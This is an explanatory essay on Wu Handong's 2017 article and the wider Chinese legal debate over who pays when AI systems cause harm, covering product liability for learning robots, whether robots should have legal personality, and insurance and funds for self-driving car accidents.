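# Wu Handong on civil liability for harm caused by AI systems

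## Who is Wu Handong, and what gap did he see in liability law?

Wu Handong (吴汉东) is a Chinese scholar of intellectual property and civil law at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law in Wuhan. In 2017 he published an early and influential survey of the legal problems that artificial intelligence raises. One of them is who should compensate a person injured by a machine that chooses its own movements. This question belongs to tort law, under which an injured person can claim compensation for a civil wrong without having a contract with the wrongdoer. Those who might owe compensation include the designer, who creates the system's software; the producer, who makes and markets the product; any operator who runs it as a service; and the user.

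Wu worked on intellectual property before he turned to AI. China Vitae, a biographical database, records that he was born in Hubei in 1951, earned a doctorate from Renmin University, became a professor of civil law, was president of Zhongnan from 2000 and served as a consultant to the Supreme Court. His early research dealt with the fair use of copyright works and with property rights in intangible things. He has also worked closely with government for much of his career. According to *Intellectual Property Dreamcatcher*, an admiring 2014 profile on the website of China's intellectual property office, CNIPA, he lectured the Politburo on intellectual property law in May 2006 and led the experts' draft of the national intellectual property strategy.

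### The 2017 article

Wu's article, 《人工智能时代的制度安排与法律规制》 ("Institutional arrangements and legal regulation in the age of artificial intelligence"), appeared in the fifth issue for 2017 of 《法律科学》, the law journal of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. That July, the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan is mostly industrial policy, but it warns that a disruptive technology may unsettle employment, law, social ethics and privacy, and it calls for research into civil and criminal responsibility for AI. Because the two texts came out so close together, the article is probably better read as a companion to the plan than as a reply.

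The survey covers much more than accidents. It discusses intelligent driving and harm caused by intelligent systems, and civil lawyers have also drawn on it for the protection of personal data. Wang Liming, a professor at Renmin University, cites it on that subject in his own survey, *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* ("New challenges to civil law scholarship in the age of AI", 2018). This account of Wu's article relies on secondary reports, not on his own text.

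Many Chinese lawyers took up AI at about the same time. Liu Yanhong, a scholar of criminal law, attacked the trend in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of the anti-intellectual turn in AI legal research") (Liu, 2019). Liu saw publications grow explosively from 2017, perhaps because of a policy signal from the State Council. In Liu's view, much of this work joined "AI" to "law" more or less at random and mistook ordinary questions about applying existing rules for deep questions of theory.

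That is a fair test for the liability problem too. Perhaps there is no gap, and the law can treat a robot that injures someone like any other faulty machine. That depends on what Chinese law already required in 2017.

### The law before AI

The Tort Liability Law, which the legislature passed in December 2009, set the general rules on liability. The older Product Quality Law supplied most of the detail on defective goods.

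Under article 6 of China's Tort Liability Law, a defendant is by default liable only for harm caused intentionally or carelessly. The victim has to prove fault unless a statute presumes it, in which case the defendant has to disprove it. Article 7 allows strict liability, or liability without proof of fault, only where a statute provides for it. So a Chinese judge who thinks that robots are dangerous cannot impose strict liability without finding a statutory rule that fits. There is a general rule for highly dangerous activities, but it typically covers things like explosives, high voltage and high-speed rail, and a robot arm in a workshop does not fit easily among them.

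The obvious candidate is product liability, the liability of producers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product. Here the victim need not show that the producer was careless. The victim must still prove three things:

- the product had a defect;
- the victim suffered harm;
- the defect caused the harm.

European law has long had much the same structure. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), a claimant in the European Union has to prove the defect and the causal link, whether or not anyone was at fault.

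Liability then depends on whether the product has a "defect", which Article 46 of the Product Quality Law defines as an unreasonable danger to people or property. Where national or industry standards exist to protect health and safety, a product that falls short of them is defective. The article does not settle whether a product that meets every standard can still be defective, and Chinese lawyers have argued about this for years. The question is important for new technology because standards tend to arrive late.

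A victim who proves all three elements can still lose. Article 41 of the Product Quality Law frees a producer who can prove any one of the following:

- the producer had not put the product into circulation;
- the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation;
- the science and technology of that time could not have revealed the defect.

Lawyers call the last of these the development-risk defence. The victim must prove the defect and causation, and the producer must prove any defence.

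The victim may sue either the producer or the seller. Whichever pays then has a right of recourse, meaning it can recover the money from the other if the other was ultimately responsible.

The Civil Code replaced the Tort Liability Law on 1 January 2021. It kept these rules nearly intact and added no special rule on harm caused by AI. The definition of a defect and the three defences stayed in the Product Quality Law.

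| Rule | Tort Liability Law (2009) | Civil Code (2021) | Product Quality Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault as the default | art. 6 | art. 1165 | – |
| Strict liability only by statute | art. 7 | art. 1166 | – |
| Producer liable for defective products | art. 41 | art. 1202 | art. 41 |
| Claim against producer or seller, with recourse between them | art. 43 | art. 1203 | art. 43 |
| Duty to warn or recall when a defect comes to light after sale | art. 46 | art. 1206 | – |
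| Definition of a defect | – | – | art. 46 |
| The producer's three defences | – | – | art. 41 |

### A robot injures a worker

Chinese writers on this subject often begin with an accident at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in the summer of 2015. A worker in his early twenties was helping to set up a robot when it struck him in the chest and crushed him against a metal plate, killing him. Wang pairs this with an incident at a technology fair in Shenzhen in November 2016. According to press reports, a robot called Xiao Pang ("Little Chubby") smashed the glass of an exhibition stand without any command to do so, and one person was hurt.

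Both cases are weaker examples than they look. Volkswagen first blamed human error, and the machine was a conventional industrial robot. In Shenzhen, the fair's organisers said that a member of the exhibitor's staff had pressed the forward button instead of the one for back. If that is true, the Xiao Pang affair is a case of carelessness and needs no new law, but if the robot moved by itself, it is a case about a defect. The legal answer depends on what happened inside the machine, which becomes hard to establish once the machine runs on learned software.

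A variation on the Volkswagen case shows why. A factory buys a robot arm that uses cameras and a trained model to decide how to move. The model keeps learning from the factory's work, and the producer sends an update every month. The arm is supposed to stop when a person comes near. In the ninth month, a worker reaches in to free a jammed part, and the arm swings and breaks the worker's shoulder. In China, work-injury insurance would normally pay the worker something regardless of who was to blame, but this worker also wants compensation from the people behind the machine.

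Liability based on fault requires someone to have been careless, but nobody ordered the arm to move. The engineers can show that they tested the model for months and followed industry practice, and the factory can show that it trained its staff. All of this may be true even though the arm injured someone. The more a system works out its own behaviour, the further the injury is from any human decision, and the harder it is to identify a careful person who would have foreseen this particular movement.

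Product liability was meant to remove that difficulty, and it partly does. The worker no longer has to prove that an engineer was careless, only that the product was defective. With an ordinary machine, an expert can often find the defect by taking the machine apart and, for example, comparing a cracked weld with the drawings. But a trained model's behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical values that training has adjusted together, and usually no single one of them is the mistake. If the arm matches the producer's specification exactly, the worker has to argue that the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, which in practice means arguing that some other way of building or training it would have been safer. That takes access to the producer's model, training data and test records, which the worker doesn't have.

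Ning and Li (2020), in *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, a paper on AI harm and the Tort Liability Law, argue that design defects in AI products are so hard to prove that the burden of proof should be reversed, so that the producer has to show the design was sound. They would also include ethical norms in the standard for a defect, so that a product built without regard for human safety could count as defective.

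An unwanted movement is also not enough by itself, because no machine is perfectly safe and article 46 requires unreasonable danger. The statute doesn't specify whether to compare the arm with a careful human worker, with other robots, or with the same robot after next month's update. A 2024 paper on updating product liability for AI, *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, proposes that courts consider several factors together, including what the producer told buyers about the product, how other products affected it, and what it had learned or received in updates since the sale. This is sensible, but it would make the worker's case longer and more expensive.

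Causation is also hard to prove. The worker may have opened a guard that should have stayed shut, the factory may have fed the model poor data, or a camera from another supplier may have blurred. Each possible cause gives somebody a reason to blame someone else. The natural way to decide between them is to rerun the events and see what changes. But by the time the case reaches court, the model has learned more and been updated several times, so the version that swung the arm no longer exists unless someone kept a copy.

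*人工智能产品责任的立法更新* would have courts presume causation in some cases, and would distinguish AI that assists a person from AI that replaces the person. This distinction affects the worker's claim. If the arm only suggests movements and a human approves them, the human's decision may count as the real cause of the injury. If the arm moves by itself, the producer has much less human conduct to blame.

Learning after sale causes the most difficulty when the producer raises a defence. The producer can say that the arm was safe when it left the warehouse and learned the dangerous movement in the factory, so the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation. The worker can reasonably reply that a machine that can learn to hit people was defective from the first day, even if the defect only became apparent in the ninth month. The development-risk defence leads to a similar dispute. The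 producer argues that no test known at the time would have revealed this movement, and the worker answers that everyone knew learned systems sometimes behave in unexpected ways and that only the details were unknown.

The worker's replies seem stronger on the whole, since a producer who chooses to sell a product that keeps learning also chooses that risk. But the wording of article 41 does not require a court to accept them. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* therefore proposes narrowing the development-risk defence according to how risky the system is, and requiring producers to monitor their products after sale. Article 46 of the Tort Liability Law, now article 1206 of the Civil Code, already requires a producer who discovers a defect after sale to warn users or recall the product in time, and makes the producer liable for harm that results from failing to do so.

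The worker must first work out whom to sue. Wang observes that the producer of an ordinary product is easy to trace, but a robot runs on an algorithm that several firms or individuals may have developed together, so it can be very hard to identify who wrote the part that failed. Wang concludes that one cannot simply hold the robot's producer liable and that responsibility should fall on whoever created the program. This is hard to reconcile with Wang's earlier claim in the same article that the Product Quality Law and the Tort Liability Law can deal with robots perfectly well for the time being. The two claims are compatible only if the existing rules, which name producers and sellers, can also cover a software designer who never made or sold the arm.

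So Liu's suspicion is half right. A court could still apply the categories of fault, defect and causation to the robot arm, but they have become harder to prove, and who is able to prove them has changed. Because the model is opaque, the worker cannot show that it was defective, and the producer may be equally unable to show that it was sound when sold. When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses, and Chinese law puts the burden of proving defect and causation on the injured worker.

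## Who does Wu think should pay when an AI system causes harm?

In Wu's view, the worker with the broken shoulder cannot claim compensation from the robot arm itself. His 2017 article denies robots legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and bear duties in one's own name, and without it the arm cannot owe anyone compensation. Some person or company therefore has to pay. Deciding which one is harder, and the detailed answers come from other Chinese writers, not from scholars' accounts of Wu's work.

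### Why the robot cannot be the defendant

The idea of suing a robot was not far-fetched in 2017. In February the European Parliament adopted a resolution that suggested "electronic personality" for autonomous robots, and in October Saudi Arabia made a talking robot called Sophia a citizen. Feng Jie's 2019 paper on whether AI can be a legal subject, *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*, sorts Chinese scholars into three groups. Some would give robots a limited legal personality, some would place them between persons and things, and some would refuse them personality. Feng cites Wu as an example of the third group.

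According to Feng's summary, Wu holds that a robot does not yet qualify as an independent subject of law, for two reasons. It is not a living natural person, and it differs from a legal person such as a company, which has an independent will and is a union of natural persons.

The first reason is weak on its own, since companies are not alive either and the law lets them own factories and pay damages. The argument therefore depends mostly on the comparison with companies, which is that an AI system has no independent will and is not a union of natural persons. A future system might have what people would call an independent will, but no future system will be a union of natural persons. The words "not yet" suggest that Wu relies mainly on the missing will. If so, his denial is a judgement about the robots of 2017 and could change, but this is a guess from one phrase in another scholar's summary.

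Feng reaches the same conclusion by applying a stricter test. To be a legal person, an entity must be able to know its rights and duties and adjust its conduct to them, and the law must also have a good reason to grant it that status. A company meets the first condition because the law counts its managers' decisions as its own. Nobody plays that role for a robot. A robot may learn that a certain movement leads to a penalty, much as a chimpanzee stops stealing bananas after a keeper hits it, but in Feng's view neither understands that the act was wrong.

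That last claim was easier to make in 2019. Today's language models can explain a legal duty fluently, and a court would find it hard to decide whether they also understand it. Feng's argument about money is stronger because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. A robot starts with no property, so somebody would have to give it the money to pay damages, and that person would really be the one paying.

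Feng gives the example of a dog owner who sets aside a small sum as the dog's "own" property, then tells a passer-by whom the dog has bitten that the dog is liable only up to that sum. Nobody would accept this, and a factory that put 50,000 yuan in the name of its robot arm would be doing the same thing. The law lets companies limit their investors' losses in a similar way because this helps people pool money and trade. But a robot has no investors to protect, so its legal personality would mostly protect the people who built or bought it.

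Ning and Li also want damages to prevent harm by making people more careful, and a judgment against a robot doesn't make any robot more careful. If the arm needs a recall or a repair, people have to arrange it.

The best case for suing the robot comes from John Frank Weaver, an American lawyer whose *人工智能机器人的法律责任* ("The legal liability of AI robots") appeared in Chinese translation in 2019. If the person supervising the system was careful, nobody else who dealt with it caused the harm, and the product had no defect, the victim can recover nothing under fault liability or product liability. Weaver would then have the system itself pay, out of insurance or a reserve.

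The gap is real, and the worker could easily be left without compensation. But creating a new legal person is an indirect way to provide the money. A statute could require the producer to keep the same reserve, and the worker would receive the same sum without anyone having to decide the robot's legal status. So Weaver has a good argument for some form of guaranteed compensation, but a much weaker one for legal personality.

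Other scholars accept that robots might become legal persons later. In *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* (2018), a paper on the legal personality of intelligent robots, Sun Zhanli treats early AI as a tool but thinks the law might grant personality to robots that become conscious and can express their own intentions. Wang similarly thinks that robots may one day evolve far enough to hold rights and duties, but that for now the law neither can nor need treat them as persons. Judging by Feng's summary, Wu is probably closer to this position than to Feng's own.

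### Misuse, hacking and faults in the system

If the robot itself cannot be liable, four parties still could be: its designer, producer, operator and user. Denying robots legal personality doesn't settle which of them should pay. Wang, for example, says that a robot's creator or manager should answer for the harm it does, but these are two different people. For robots that infringe copyright, Wang asks whether the producer and seller should pay under product liability or whether the owner should, and leaves the question for further research.

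Neither Wang nor Feng says that Wu classifies accidents by what went wrong. Ning and Li offer such a classification but don't discuss Wu.

If a person orders a robot to hurt someone, the robot is a weapon and the ordinary rules apply to whoever gave the order. If a hacker breaks into a system and causes a crash, the hacker should bear the final cost. If a user misuses a sound product, the user pays and product liability does not apply. If the system itself causes the harm, Ning and Li want the final cost to fall on the designer for faulty software, on the producer for faulty manufacture, and on the seller for the seller's own wrongdoing, such as passing off poor goods as good ones.

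The rule on hackers protects producers less than it appears to. Under Ning and Li's scheme, the victim may claim from the producer, designer or seller, which must then recover the money from the party ultimately responsible. Hackers are hard to find and often have no money, so the loss would tend to stay with the company that paid first. That company would surely argue that its product had no defect and that a criminal caused the crash. Ning and Li don't say whether a system is defective merely because someone broke into it, and that defence would largely depend on the answer.

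When a system learns from the people around it, misuse is hard to separate from a fault in the system. Ning and Li imagine a self-driving car that has learned to drift and causes an accident by drifting into a parking space. They blame the designer, who should not have let the car learn to drift. That seems right, but it leaves rather few cases that count as misuse. If factory staff keep reaching past the arm's guard and the arm learns to carry on moving, the staff have behaved badly, but the designer has also built an arm that learns from bad behaviour.

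### The case for product liability

Ning and Li arrive at product liability mostly by ruling out the alternatives. Ordinary fault liability does not fit, because someone riding in a driverless car is only a passenger. The rules on traffic accidents and medical harm can settle whether the vehicle's side or the hospital's side owes the victim something, but not who among the people behind the machine should finally pay. Ning and Li also reject some writers' comparison of AI to an agent acting for a principal, because an agent has a personality and interests of its own and AI has neither.

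The remaining option is liability for highly dangerous activities, which falls on whoever carries on the activity for profit, in this case the operator. Ning and Li reject it because operators cannot control a system that makes its own decisions and keeps learning, so making them pay would not prevent accidents. Product liability fits, with some changes, because AI systems are manufactured for sale, which is what Chinese law means by a product.

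The step about operators is weak. A factory decides where to put the arm, how fast to run it, whom to train and when to switch it off, and these decisions affect how many people get hurt. Ning and Li seem to accept this earlier in their paper, where they say that liability would make designers, producers and operators take safety more seriously. But the rule they draft covers only designers, producers and sellers. They also say that a producer cannot control what the system decides after sale, so it is hard to see why lack of control should excuse the operator but not the producer.

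The best reply is that producers had control earlier. A producer chooses whether to sell a learning machine, which software to put in it and what price to charge for the risk, and an operator cannot undo a bad choice about any of these. This is a good reason to hold producers strictly liable, but it does not justify exempting operators, who are still liable for carelessness under the default rule when no special rule covers them.

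The table compares Wu's view, as Feng reports it, with Ning and Li's proposal. Ning and Li propose nothing for operators, so the entry for operators follows from the default rule.

| Party | Wu, as Feng reports him | Ning and Li's proposal | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Not a legal person, so not liable | Not liable | – |
| Designer | No rule reported | Strict liability for defects | Victim: harm that came from the design. Designer: that the design was sound or did not cause the harm |
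| Producer | No rule reported | Strict liability for defects | Victim: defect, harm and causation, where the fault lies in manufacture or warnings |
| Operator | No rule reported | None; fault by default | Victim: carelessness, harm and causation |
| User | No rule reported | Liable for misuse | Victim: misuse, harm and causation |

### Should designers have to prove that their software was sound?

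Ning and Li want victims to be able to sue designers, as well as the producers and sellers they can already sue. They propose this because one firm often writes the software while another builds the machine, and because they think many AI accidents start in the software. The change makes no difference when the producer's own team wrote the software, since the designer and producer are then the same party.

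Their second change, the reversed burden of proof, matters more. To shift the burden, the worker would only have to show, from how the arm behaved, that its design caused the injury. The designer could then escape liability only by disproving the defect or its causal link to the injury. Ning and Li keep the normal burden of proof for manufacturing faults and missing warnings, such as a bad tyre or a poor manual, because victims can prove those in the usual way.

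This would help the worker greatly, because the designer holds the evidence the worker lacks and would have a strong reason to keep a copy of every version. But the worker would still have to get past the first stage. An arm that swings because of a bad model looks much like one that swings because a camera has blurred, so watching the arm may not be enough to identify the cause. The proposal would work better if the worker had to show only that the arm moved in a way no safe arm should, and the companies then had to sort out the cause among themselves.

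A designer will object that the reversed burden of proof amounts to liability for everything, because nobody can prove that a trained model was sound if nobody can fully explain it. Whether this is true depends on what a court means by "sound". Ning and Li suggest a possible test in their discussion of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They argue that the car had no defect if it detected her but could not have avoided her, and that it was unreasonably dangerous if it failed to detect her or reacted too slowly. A designer can meet a test like that with sensor records and stopping distances, without fully explaining the model. The test is less helpful when the system detects everything but chooses badly.

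Ning and Li would address bad choices by adding ethical norms to the standard for a defect. One of their examples is a car that must cross a double yellow line to avoid a child, which almost everyone would want it to do. People disagree about harder cases, such as a choice between a passenger and a pedestrian, and a designer could not know in advance which choice a court would call a defect. The proposal needs published standards to work fairly, and Ning and Li ask for national or industry standards soon.

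Ning and Li would let designers use the producer's three defences, including the development-risk defence, but read that one narrowly. A designer who could have foreseen the general kind of risk is liable, even if no one could have prevented it. This turns the worker's reply from the ninth month into a rule. The defence would therefore rarely help designers in cases about learning. Ning and Li might have admitted this more openly, since they also say that the defences are there to protect innovation.

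Wang's worry about finding the programmer looks less serious under this scheme, because a worker who can also sue the producer doesn't need to find the programmer. The producer, who presumably knows where the software came from, can then seek recourse. Wang also urged the drafters of the Civil Code to provide for AI while leaving room for the technology to develop. They made no such provision for accidents, and Wang (2022), in *New Challenges Posed by Robots to China's Civil Code*, was still calling for an updated code.

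Hong Wu, a different scholar from Wu Handong, rejects this whole approach. *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* opposes both AI personality and the expansion of product liability. Hong Wu argues that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability, and would keep fault as the general rule because it lets a court examine what each party did. This is an advantage over Ning and Li's draft, which pays little attention to what operators do. But the worker would again have to prove carelessness when everyone may have been careful. Combining fault liability for operators and users with strict liability for designers and producers has smaller drawbacks than either rule alone.

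### Is robot liability a false problem?

Liu would say that much of this debate should never have started. Liu argues that if the Volkswagen accident belongs to AI law, then so do injuries from tractors. Liu also mocks scholars who discuss thefts from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, even though China has had cash machines since 1987.

Liu is harshest about robot personality. Liu considers Sophia's citizenship a publicity stunt, and the question of robot personality that scholars drew from it a completely false one. Liu asks whether programmers would need an AI system's consent to change its code if it had rights, and whether anyone could still own it. Liu also argues that if insurance or a fund paid for the harm it caused, the money would still come from people.

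Liu does not name Wu, and both reject legal personality for robots. Liu's criticism applies to Wu only if answering the question at all was a waste of time. That seems unfair, because the European Parliament had put electronic personality on the political agenda and somebody had to explain what was wrong with it.

Liu's broader objection to proposals like Ning and Li's is more serious. Liu argues that scholars mistake questions of application for questions of theory, and that those who answer each new problem with a new statute damage the system as a whole. The argument is about criminal law, but it also applies to accidents. For example, a civil court might not need a new rule to hold the designer of the robot arm liable if it accepts that a firm that writes software for the arm has produced part of it.

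The burden of proof is harder to change through interpretation. However a court interprets the word "defect", the worker still has to prove that there was one, and a clear change to that rule has to come from the legislature. Liu's demanding definition of AI doesn't help much here either. Liu reserves the term for systems with features such as self-knowledge, goals and creativity, which is a sensible test for deciding whether a robot is a person. The arm would fail that test, and the worker would still have to prove a defect.

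## How would self-driving cars, insurance and compensation funds work?

A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car in China is in a better position than the factory worker, who has to prove that the robot arm was defective. The pedestrian can usually claim from the car's insurer and then from whoever is responsible for the car, and leave them to argue with the producer about the software. Traffic law worked this way long before AI became a concern, and many proposals for self-driving cars build on it.

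Wu's 2017 survey discusses intelligent driving, but other scholars have mostly cited it for other purposes. Shi Guanbin's 2019 article on whether AI can be a legal person, *人工智能民事主体资格论*, cites it only for its denial of robot personality. Shi, Wang and Feng Jie don't report whom Wu counts as the driver, when he would shift responsibility from the driver to someone else, what he proposes on insurance and funds, or which foreign models he uses. His denial of personality applies to cars as well as robot arms, so a driver, an owner, a company or an insurer would have to compensate an injured pedestrian.

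### Who is driving?

China's national standard classifies cars by level of automation, from 0 to 5. Shen (2024) explains in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）* that it follows an American scale. Up to level 2, the car only assists the driver, who must supervise it throughout. At level 3, the system drives under set conditions, but a human must take over on request. A level 4 car doesn't need a human to take over within its set conditions, and a level 5 car can drive itself anywhere.

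National statutes do not use these levels. The International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* notes that the legislature wrote the Road Traffic Safety Law and the Civil Code for human drivers. Neither law specifies who the driver is from level 3 upwards, or how liability and insurance should work. Shi recalls that regulators in the United States told Google that its self-driving system could count as the "driver". That may help with rules about keeping a proper lookout, but software has no money to pay compensation.

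Level 3 is the hardest case. Shi describes a proposal by Zhao Shenhao under which the driver is liable for ignoring a request to take over, and the producer is liable if the system should have made a request and didn't. This seems fair, but without a minimum warning time, a producer could shift liability to the driver by programming the car to hand back control whenever a crash looked likely, even if only a second remained. Long Min would hold the producer responsible at every level and never the driver. That would stop producers from shifting liability this way, but it would also excuse a level 3 driver who has fallen asleep.

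In Weaver's view, people must supervise AI meant to improve their own performance, but not AI meant for their convenience. Under this test, someone taking a driverless taxi home has no duty to watch the road.

### What a pedestrian can already claim

Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law sets the order of payment. The compulsory insurer pays first, up to a limit that since September 2020 has been 200,000 yuan per accident: 180,000 for death or disability, 18,000 for medical costs and 2,000 for property damage. The policy covers only people outside the car, so a passenger in a driverless taxi would have to claim compensation another way.

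For the rest of the loss, article 76 has different rules for collisions between cars and collisions with pedestrians. When two cars collide, each side pays according to its fault. When a car hits a pedestrian who was not at fault, the car's side pays. If the pedestrian was partly at fault, the car's side pays less, and if the car's side was not at fault, it pays no more than 10 per cent. It pays nothing if the pedestrian caused the collision on purpose.

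These rules overlap when neither side was at fault, which is fairly unusual with human drivers but could become common with driverless cars. If a careful pedestrian is hurt and nobody behind the car was careless, one rule gives the pedestrian full compensation and another gives at most 10 per cent. Full compensation seems the better reading. The 10 per cent limit comes straight after the rule on pedestrians' fault and makes most sense as the extreme case of that rule. Applying the limit to careful pedestrians would take away most of what the article has just given them, although the wording doesn't rule this out.

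China also has a road accident assistance fund, which gets part of its money from compulsory insurance premiums and from fines on owners who fail to insure. The fund advances emergency treatment and funeral costs when treatment costs more than the compulsory policy covers, when the vehicle has no such policy, or when the driver flees. It can then recover these payments from whoever is liable. It does not replace years of lost income, so it is much narrower than a general compensation fund.

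### Shenzhen, Beijing and the national pilot

Shenzhen's rules on self-driving cars, in force since August 2022, specify who pays when the vehicle's side is liable. According to Law.asia's *China's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, if the car has a driver, the driver pays, and at level 3 the driver must respond immediately to a request to take over. For driverless cars at levels 4 and 5, the owner or operations manager pays. If a defect caused the harm, whoever paid can then seek compensation from the producer or seller.

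This spares the pedestrian the worker's problem of proving a defect but passes it to the owner. A taxi company with thousands of cars has driving records, engineers and some bargaining power over the producer. A family that owns one level 4 car has none of these, so it is about as badly placed as the worker.

Beijing's rules took effect in April 2025. Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, argue that conditions were not yet ripe for a national law, so cities had to regulate first. Beijing's regulations may not contradict national statutes, whereas Shenzhen, as a special economic zone, may depart from them within the zone. A pedestrian injured in Beijing therefore still claims first under article 76, with the compulsory insurer paying first and the vehicle's side next. Any later recourse against the producer is under product liability law.

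Four ministries launched a national pilot for level 3 and level 4 cars in November 2023. Duan, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*, explain that the carmaker and the body that will use the cars must apply together, and that a safety operator must sit in the driver's seat. The user body also takes on duties concerning accident liability, and the lawyers infer that it must be able to run a full service. An article on the investment platform Longport reports that pilot vehicles need at least 5 million yuan of accident liability insurance. This is 25 times the compulsory limit, above which the Road Traffic Safety Law determines who pays.

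### A loss of 1,000,000 yuan

Suppose an empty level 4 taxi in Shenzhen hits a pedestrian who was crossing carefully. One company owns and operates the taxi. The pedestrian loses 1,000,000 yuan: 150,000 for medical costs, 845,000 for disability and lost income, and 5,000 for damaged belongings.

Each part of the loss exceeds its limit under the compulsory policy, so the compulsory insurer pays 18,000, 180,000 and 2,000 yuan, or 200,000 in all. The company owes the remaining 800,000. If it has a 5 million yuan policy like the one in the national pilot, the insurer that issued that policy pays the 800,000. Otherwise the company pays it itself.

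If the company proves that the taxi's software was defective, it can recover the 800,000 from the producer, or its insurer can in its place. If nobody can prove a defect, the company or its insurer bears the 800,000. Either way, the pedestrian receives the full million, as long as the company can pay.

| | Defect proved | No defect proved, vehicle's side pays in full | No defect proved, 10 per cent limit applies |
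|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurer | 200,000 | 200,000 | 19,900 |
| Company or its other insurer | 0 after recourse | 800,000 | 98,010 at most |
| Producer | 800,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian receives | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 117,910 at most |
| Pedestrian's uncovered loss | 0 | 0 | 882,090 at least |

The last column shows how much compensation depends on the meaning of "fault". If the vehicle's side bears no responsibility for the accident, the limits of the compulsory policy also fall, to 19,900 yuan in total. That leaves 980,100 yuan, of which the company owes at most a tenth. Two courts that agree on every fact about the crash but define fault differently could therefore reach totals more than 880,000 yuan apart.

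One way to reduce this risk would be to judge the car's behaviour as if a person had been driving. If a careful human would have braked and the taxi did not, the vehicle's side would be at fault, even if every engineer had been careful.

The pedestrian's own carelessness can reduce what the company owes. If the pedestrian crossed against a red light and a court cut the company's share by 30 per cent, the company would owe 560,000 yuan instead of 800,000. The pedestrian would receive 760,000 yuan in total, including 200,000 from the compulsory insurance.

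The weakest point is that the company may be unable to pay. If it has no further insurance and goes bankrupt, the pedestrian can still sue the producer, but then has to prove a defect after all. The assistance fund might help with the hospital bill. The result is also unfair to a private owner, even a solvent one, who would owe 800,000 yuan for a self-driving car's crash that the owner could not have prevented.

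A good argument for having the producer buy the insurance is that the producer knows most about the software and can include the premium in the price of the car. Shi reports that Si Xiao and Cao Jianfeng proposed this in 2017, and Zhang, Tie and Zhou (2025) also base their scheme on compulsory insurance bought by producers. But an owner who skips repairs or sends the car out in a storm also adds to the risk, so owners should probably bear some of the cost.

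### What became of Europe's electronic persons?

Much of the Chinese debate about compensation funds refers to the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017. In it, the Parliament asked the European Commission to study several options, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and electronic personality. None of these was binding law.

Feng Jue (2020) examines the details of the Parliament's proposal in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*, a paper on which assets should pay for self-driving accidents. Feng Jue is not Feng Jie, whose work on robot personality came up earlier. The Parliament considered either one general fund for all smart autonomous robots or a separate fund for each category of robot, but did not suggest a fund for each machine. It also linked electronic personality to robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties, a condition that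 Feng Jue thinks other researchers have ignored.

The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but dropped it in 2025. The European Union did adopt a new product liability directive in 2024, which treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. So Europe has mainly responded by expanding producers' liability.

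### Should the car have its own money?

Some Chinese scholars still wanted to give the car a limited legal personality. Xu Zhongyuan's proposal on liability for smart cars, *论智能汽车侵权责任立法* (2019), centres on this idea. As Feng Jue summarises it, carmakers, developers and drivers would pay into a fund, the law would give the car an "instrumental personality", and the fund would serve as the car's assets when it owed damages. On Shi's account of an earlier article by Xu, "instrumental" means that the car would become a legal person because this is useful to people, as it is with companies, and not because the car has any moral standing.

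Shi proposes a more detailed scheme, in which compulsory insurance would give each robot its first assets, rather like a company's registered capital. The owner would hold the robot's earnings, but they could be used to compensate victims once the insurance ran out. After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again. If insurers refused, the robot would have to stop dealing with other people, and an owner who let it carry on would be jointly liable for everything it did.

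In *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护*, Shi (2018) presents this insurance as an addition to product liability, so a victim who could prove a defect could still claim from the producer. If nobody could prove a defect, the victim might not be fully compensated. Suppose the taxi had a policy worth 200,000 yuan and had earned another 100,000. If the taxi alone were liable, the pedestrian would receive 300,000 yuan of the million, whereas in Shenzhen the owner would owe the rest. A big enough policy would cover the full million whether the taxi or the owner were liable.

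Shi gives only lukewarm support to legal personality for self-driving cars, seeing no theoretical obstacle to it but no urgent need, because product liability or special insurance could deal with accidents. Shi also writes that no scholar seems to have proposed personality for this purpose. Xu had proposed it about eight months earlier, but Shi's point about the alternatives is still valid.

Feng Jue accepts that usefulness is the right test but argues that the car fails it. Companies are allowed to shield their investors from creditors because they pool scattered money and use it productively. Giving each car its own fund instead divides pooled money into thousands of small funds that sit idle until there is an accident.

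A separate fund for each car also ties up money that could pay for other cars' accidents. If 1,000 cars each have a fund of 50,000 yuan, the funds hold 50 million yuan in total. If one car then causes a loss of 1 million yuan, its own fund covers a twentieth of the loss, and the 49.95 million yuan in the other 999 funds can't be used for the rest. A common pool of the same size could pay for 50 such accidents. This is a strong objection to separate funds, but it mostly doesn't apply to Shi's scheme, because an insurer pools the premiums even when every robot has its own policy.

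Other writers have compared such a fund to the *peculium* of Roman law. This was property that the head of a household let a son or slave use in business, and it capped what the head owed for their debts. Feng Jue replies that sons and slaves were human beings who could trade with the property. Running thousands of self-driving taxis as separate businesses would cost far more than letting one company run them all, even though each taxi earns fares and so might seem to trade too.

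### Does a fund need personality?

Making the car a legal person might help, because the car itself could then be liable. Liability insurance normally pays only if the policyholder is liable, so the policy may pay the victim nothing in Weaver's case, where everyone was careful and the product had no defect.

However, a statute can get the same result more directly. Article 76 already puts liability on the vehicle's side when the pedestrian is blameless, at least on the better reading. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Xu cites, makes a car's insurer pay for accidents it causes while driving itself. The insurer may then recover the money from whoever else is liable. China's road accident fund doesn't require legal personality for cars either, because someone has to manage the money but the car doesn't have to own it.

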